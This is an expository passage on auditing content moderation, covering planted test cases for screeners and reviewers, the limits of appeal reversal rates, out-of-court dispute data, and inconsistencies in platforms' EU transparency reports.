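An auditor can measure recall by sending 300 posts that she knows to be harmful through the system and counting how many it flags. If it flags 90 percent, her estimate is accurate to within about three and a half points. This takes a tiny fraction of the work of random sampling because she doesn't have to search for misses. However, the result applies only to the kinds of harm in her test, and the posts that the detector misses in practice may be of kinds that nobody thought to include.

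Airports have used planted cases for years to test the people who screen luggage. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener may never see one at work, and her supervisor can't judge her by how many she finds. A system called threat image projection therefore adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The system tells the screener straight away if she has caught a planted image, and it records her hit rate. Many countries require airports to use it. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

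At the European airport the researchers studied, screeners caught 88 percent of the planted threat images. To find out how convincing the images were, the researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. They deliberately drew a quarter of the sample from images that screeners had missed, about twice the usual share, and then corrected the results for this, as the auditor does when she reweights her high-scoring posts.

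The screeners judged that 34 percent of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Only 8 percent of the images with the weapon inside a bag had such problems, compared with 65 percent of those with it among loose items in a tray. A screener who recognises a planted gun by its odd position may not notice a real one, so the 88 percent could overstate how well screeners find real weapons.

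Planted cases may improve people's attention as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among distorted Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the students also saw 50 extra displays, with feedback on whether each contained a T and where it was. Some students saw the extra displays in a single batch halfway through, and half of these contained a T. For others, the extra displays were scattered among the rest, and every one contained a T.

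Both arrangements helped students find more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. This is a better result than in Wolfe's laboratory, where the burst of practice raised false alarms as well as correct detections. The students took slightly longer to decide that a display had no T, 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

In later experiments in the series with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for whichever kind appeared more often in the test displays. Feedback alone did not account for the benefit. Becker and colleagues conclude that people search better because the tests make that kind of target seem more common. If so, planting obvious threats will not make a platform's reviewers better at noticing veiled ones. The evidence comes from students searching for letters, so the size of the effect on people reading posts or medical claims is unknown.

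A platform needs many test posts to make a rare problem seem common. If 10 posts in every 1,000 are harmful, it has to add 100 harmful test posts to each 1,000 to raise the share to 10 percent, which gives its reviewers a tenth more work. Measuring how often the whole team catches harmful posts takes far fewer tests. Measuring one person takes longer, because a reviewer who gets five tests a day needs a month of work to complete 100. If she catches 88 of them, her true rate could be from about 80 to 93 percent, so a manager should not rank her below a colleague who caught 91.

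The tests need some harmless cases too, ideally ones that look harmful, because otherwise a reviewer who removes everything will get a perfect score. The platform has to make sure that planted posts never reach users and planted commands never run, even if the reviewer approves them.

Auditors can give models the same tests, and some that would be awkward to give a person. An auditor can give the evaluator the neighbour's post twice, first with the man's message and then without it. The evaluator should allow the post when the message is included and answer that the evidence is insufficient when it is missing. She can repeat the test after every change of model or policy, as long as the engineers don't train the model on her test cases. If they do, a good score may mean only that the model has learned the answers.

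### What appeals measure

Appeals cost the platform no searching, because users bring the cases themselves. They can also supply facts that an auditor would not have, such as where a quotation came from. But the users who appeal are not a random sample, so the share who win is a poor measure of how often the platform is wrong. Consider two invented platforms that each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

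| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 200 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 475 | 240 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 29% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as Platform A, yet its users win appeals slightly less often. On Platform A, 40 percent of people with a good case appeal, compared with 5 percent on Platform B, where the form is hard to find. A manager at Platform B could report a stable reversal rate and fewer appeals while the moderation got worse.

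The European Commission reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30 percent of 165 million appealed decisions. This figure has the same limitation, because either column in the table would produce much the same percentage. The ease of appealing also varies. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

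A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong either. The second reviewer may be wrong, or the platform may restore a borderline post to avoid a dispute.

Out-of-court bodies give an independent view of the cases that reach them. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reports in its *Transparency Report* that it received over 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. About 12,400 were within its remit, and it decided more than 10,200. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59 percent. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Decisions took 65 days on average.

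The default decisions are missing data, and counting them as platform errors would give an overturn rate of 88 percent. Most concern suspended accounts, where the centre asks for the last piece of content that broke the rules. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile.

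As a result, the cases where people may have the most to lose get the least independent review. The centre could assess fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned 35 percent of them. The rate for suspensions in general could be higher or lower, depending on why the platforms sent those cases and not the others.

The 59 percent also depends on who brings disputes. The centre overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave content up. Three campaigning organisations brought over 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes about content left up, and the centre agreed with them 68 percent of the time. These organisations look for hate speech that platforms have failed to remove, so their success rate reflects their skill in choosing cases as well as the platforms' mistakes.

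Those disputes are still useful because they reveal misses that random sampling would rarely find. The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts that attacked Roma people, refugees and other groups. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84 percent of the cases it reviewed, and most of the posts were in Slovak and had either escaped the automated filters or never been assessed. These results don't show what share of Slovak hate speech a platform misses, but they give an auditor reason to draw her next sample from Slovak posts, and she can estimate the share from that sample.

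It's unclear how often platforms use the information. The centre issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, and it knows of only a handful that a platform carried out.

### What platforms report about their accuracy

Since July 2025, very large platforms have had to use a standard template for their twice-yearly EU reports, which must include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports to use the template came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

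The figures do not all measure the same thing, although most look excellent. A platform's accuracy, precision and recall together imply what share of the cases it tested were harmful. TikTok reported an accuracy of 0.918, a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.938. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, its software would catch 938 and miss 62. At that precision, it would also wrongly flag 23 harmless cases, making 85 errors in all. An accuracy of 0.918 means that errors were 8.2 percent of the cases tested, so there would be about 1,037 cases, 96 percent of them harmful.

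The last column gives the result of the same calculation for four of the platforms whose figures Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of cases that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

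Snapchat's figures can't describe a single set of cases, because they imply a total smaller than the number of harmful cases. The company may have averaged results from different countries or systems. The other three platforms evidently tested very different mixtures of cases, so nobody can conclude that X's software is better than YouTube's.

TikTok's mixture can't be a sample of everything people upload, because the company removed about 0.5 percent of uploaded videos worldwide in late 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok's recall, 93.8 percent, also equals the share of violating content that its software acted on without human review. That could be a coincidence, but more likely TikTok counted a post as missed only if somebody else later found it. Harmful posts that nobody found would then not count, just as they don't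 count in the share of removals that Meta's systems find before users complain.

Precision is easier to interpret. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8 percent of them (about 105 million) automatically. According to its report, as quoted by Social Media Today, 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If the other 2.4 percent were wrong, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, or some 13,700 a day.

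The number depends on what "confirmed" means. If TikTok rechecked a random sample of the removals, 2.5 million is a fair estimate. If it counted a removal as correct unless a user appealed successfully, the true number is probably higher, since most people never appeal.

TikTok's worldwide figures give a rough comparison. In the last quarter of 2025, it removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8 percent, according to Business Cafe. That is twice the error rate the EU figure implies, although it covers only videos and includes all countries and removals by people as well as software. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 188.3 million videos and reinstated about 6.3 million after appeals, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, so the share fell to 3.3 percent. TikTok may have made fewer mistakes, but the share would also fall if fewer people appealed or if TikTok rejected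 more of their appeals.

Comparisons over time have similar problems. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent on 27.8 million EU removals in the first half of 2025. If the other 0.8 percent were wrongful removals, there were about 222,000 of them. The later figure of 2.5 million is about eleven times as high, but this doesn't show that TikTok's moderation became eleven times worse. The later total included comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes, and TikTok may have calculated its "accuracy rate" differently.

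An error rate can look much smaller when it is calculated as a share of all content rather than of removals. Meta says that less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter "was removed incorrectly". If the total was 200 billion, almost 200 million items could have been wrongly removed. Meta also says that about one in ten removals is wrong, a figure far more useful to someone whose post has just been removed.

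### Two EU records that should match

The EU's public database of statements of reasons is a second way to check some of these claims. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the database and the transparency reports now use the same categories, which allows large-scale consistency checks.

Trujillo and colleagues ran those checks on eight platforms for the second half of 2025 and found substantial inconsistencies at every one. The table compares the number of actions that platforms said they took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, which should be the same in both records:

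| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, platforms sometimes filed more in the database than they reported. Snapchat filed about 1.76 million of these and reported 2,961.

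The two records also differ on how much of the work software does. Pinterest marked 99 percent of its decisions in the database as partly automated, but stated in its report that a very large share were fully automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. A researcher counting how many people lost a post without human involvement would get a different answer from each source.

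The study can't establish which record is right, or whether the platforms judged the posts correctly. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two records and interpret the same terms differently. On their five-point scale, X scored 1.0 for its database entries and 4.7 for its report. These scores involve some judgement, unlike the mismatched totals.

The reports are also too coarse to reveal uneven treatment. Platforms are supposed to give accuracy figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave none. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, so a Hungarian speaker in Romania can learn little from their figures about how well the software handles her posts.

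Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of each report before publication. Those changes would catch wrong formats and totals that don't add up, but a precision of 0.976 would not be meaningful unless the platform also published how it drew its sample, how many cases the sample contained, and who judged them. The yearly independent audits required of the largest platforms would be well suited to verifying this, because an auditor with access to the logs could draw her own 3,000 cases.

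### Using the results

The auditor has to record why each decision was wrong, because the platform can't work out what to change from an error rate alone. Suppose she checks 3,000 automatic removals and finds 60 mistakes, an error rate of 2 percent. In 30 of them, a person was quoting abuse to report it. Another 18 were removals of harmless posts in one dialect, and the remaining 12 have nothing in common.

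The quotations suggest that the fault is in the policy layer. The detector correctly found a slur in each post, so retraining it would be the wrong remedy. The platform should rewrite the rule, replay it on saved cases and run it in shadow before it takes effect. It should also restore the 30 posts in the sample and look for others that the old rule wrongly removed. If the platform automatically removes 10,000 posts a day, the rule wrongly removes about 100 of them, or about 6,500 over the 65 days that an average out-of-court dispute takes. That is a good reason not to wait for appeals to reveal the fault.

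To retrain the model on the dialect, engineers need correctly labelled examples, which they can't get until the platform employs somebody who understands it. In the meantime, the platform could stop automatically removing posts in that dialect unless other evidence supports the removal. The 12 scattered mistakes may have no particular remedy. A stricter threshold might prevent some of them, but the detector would then miss more posts that break the rules.

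Test results can guide staffing in a similar way. If reviewers catch most planted cases in the morning and far fewer late in a shift, shorter shifts or more breaks should help. If they miss more on days with a long queue, the caseload is probably too high. If one team does badly at all hours and caseloads, it may need training, or its written guidance may be unclear.

These checks need few people, but they must be skilled. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Reviewing a sample of 3,000 removals would take 25 of them one day. Even a company that automates nearly all its decisions can therefore measure their accuracy, provided it keeps enough experienced staff in each language to identify the wrong ones.

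The platform should decide before the audit what result will make it act. With the costs given earlier and an accurate reviewer, automatic removal stops being the cheapest choice once more than 10 percent of the removals are wrong. If the platform has written that limit down, the team that built the rule will find it harder to explain away a result of 12 percent. Somebody outside that team should draw the sample, and the next test should not reuse cases that engineers used to correct the system.
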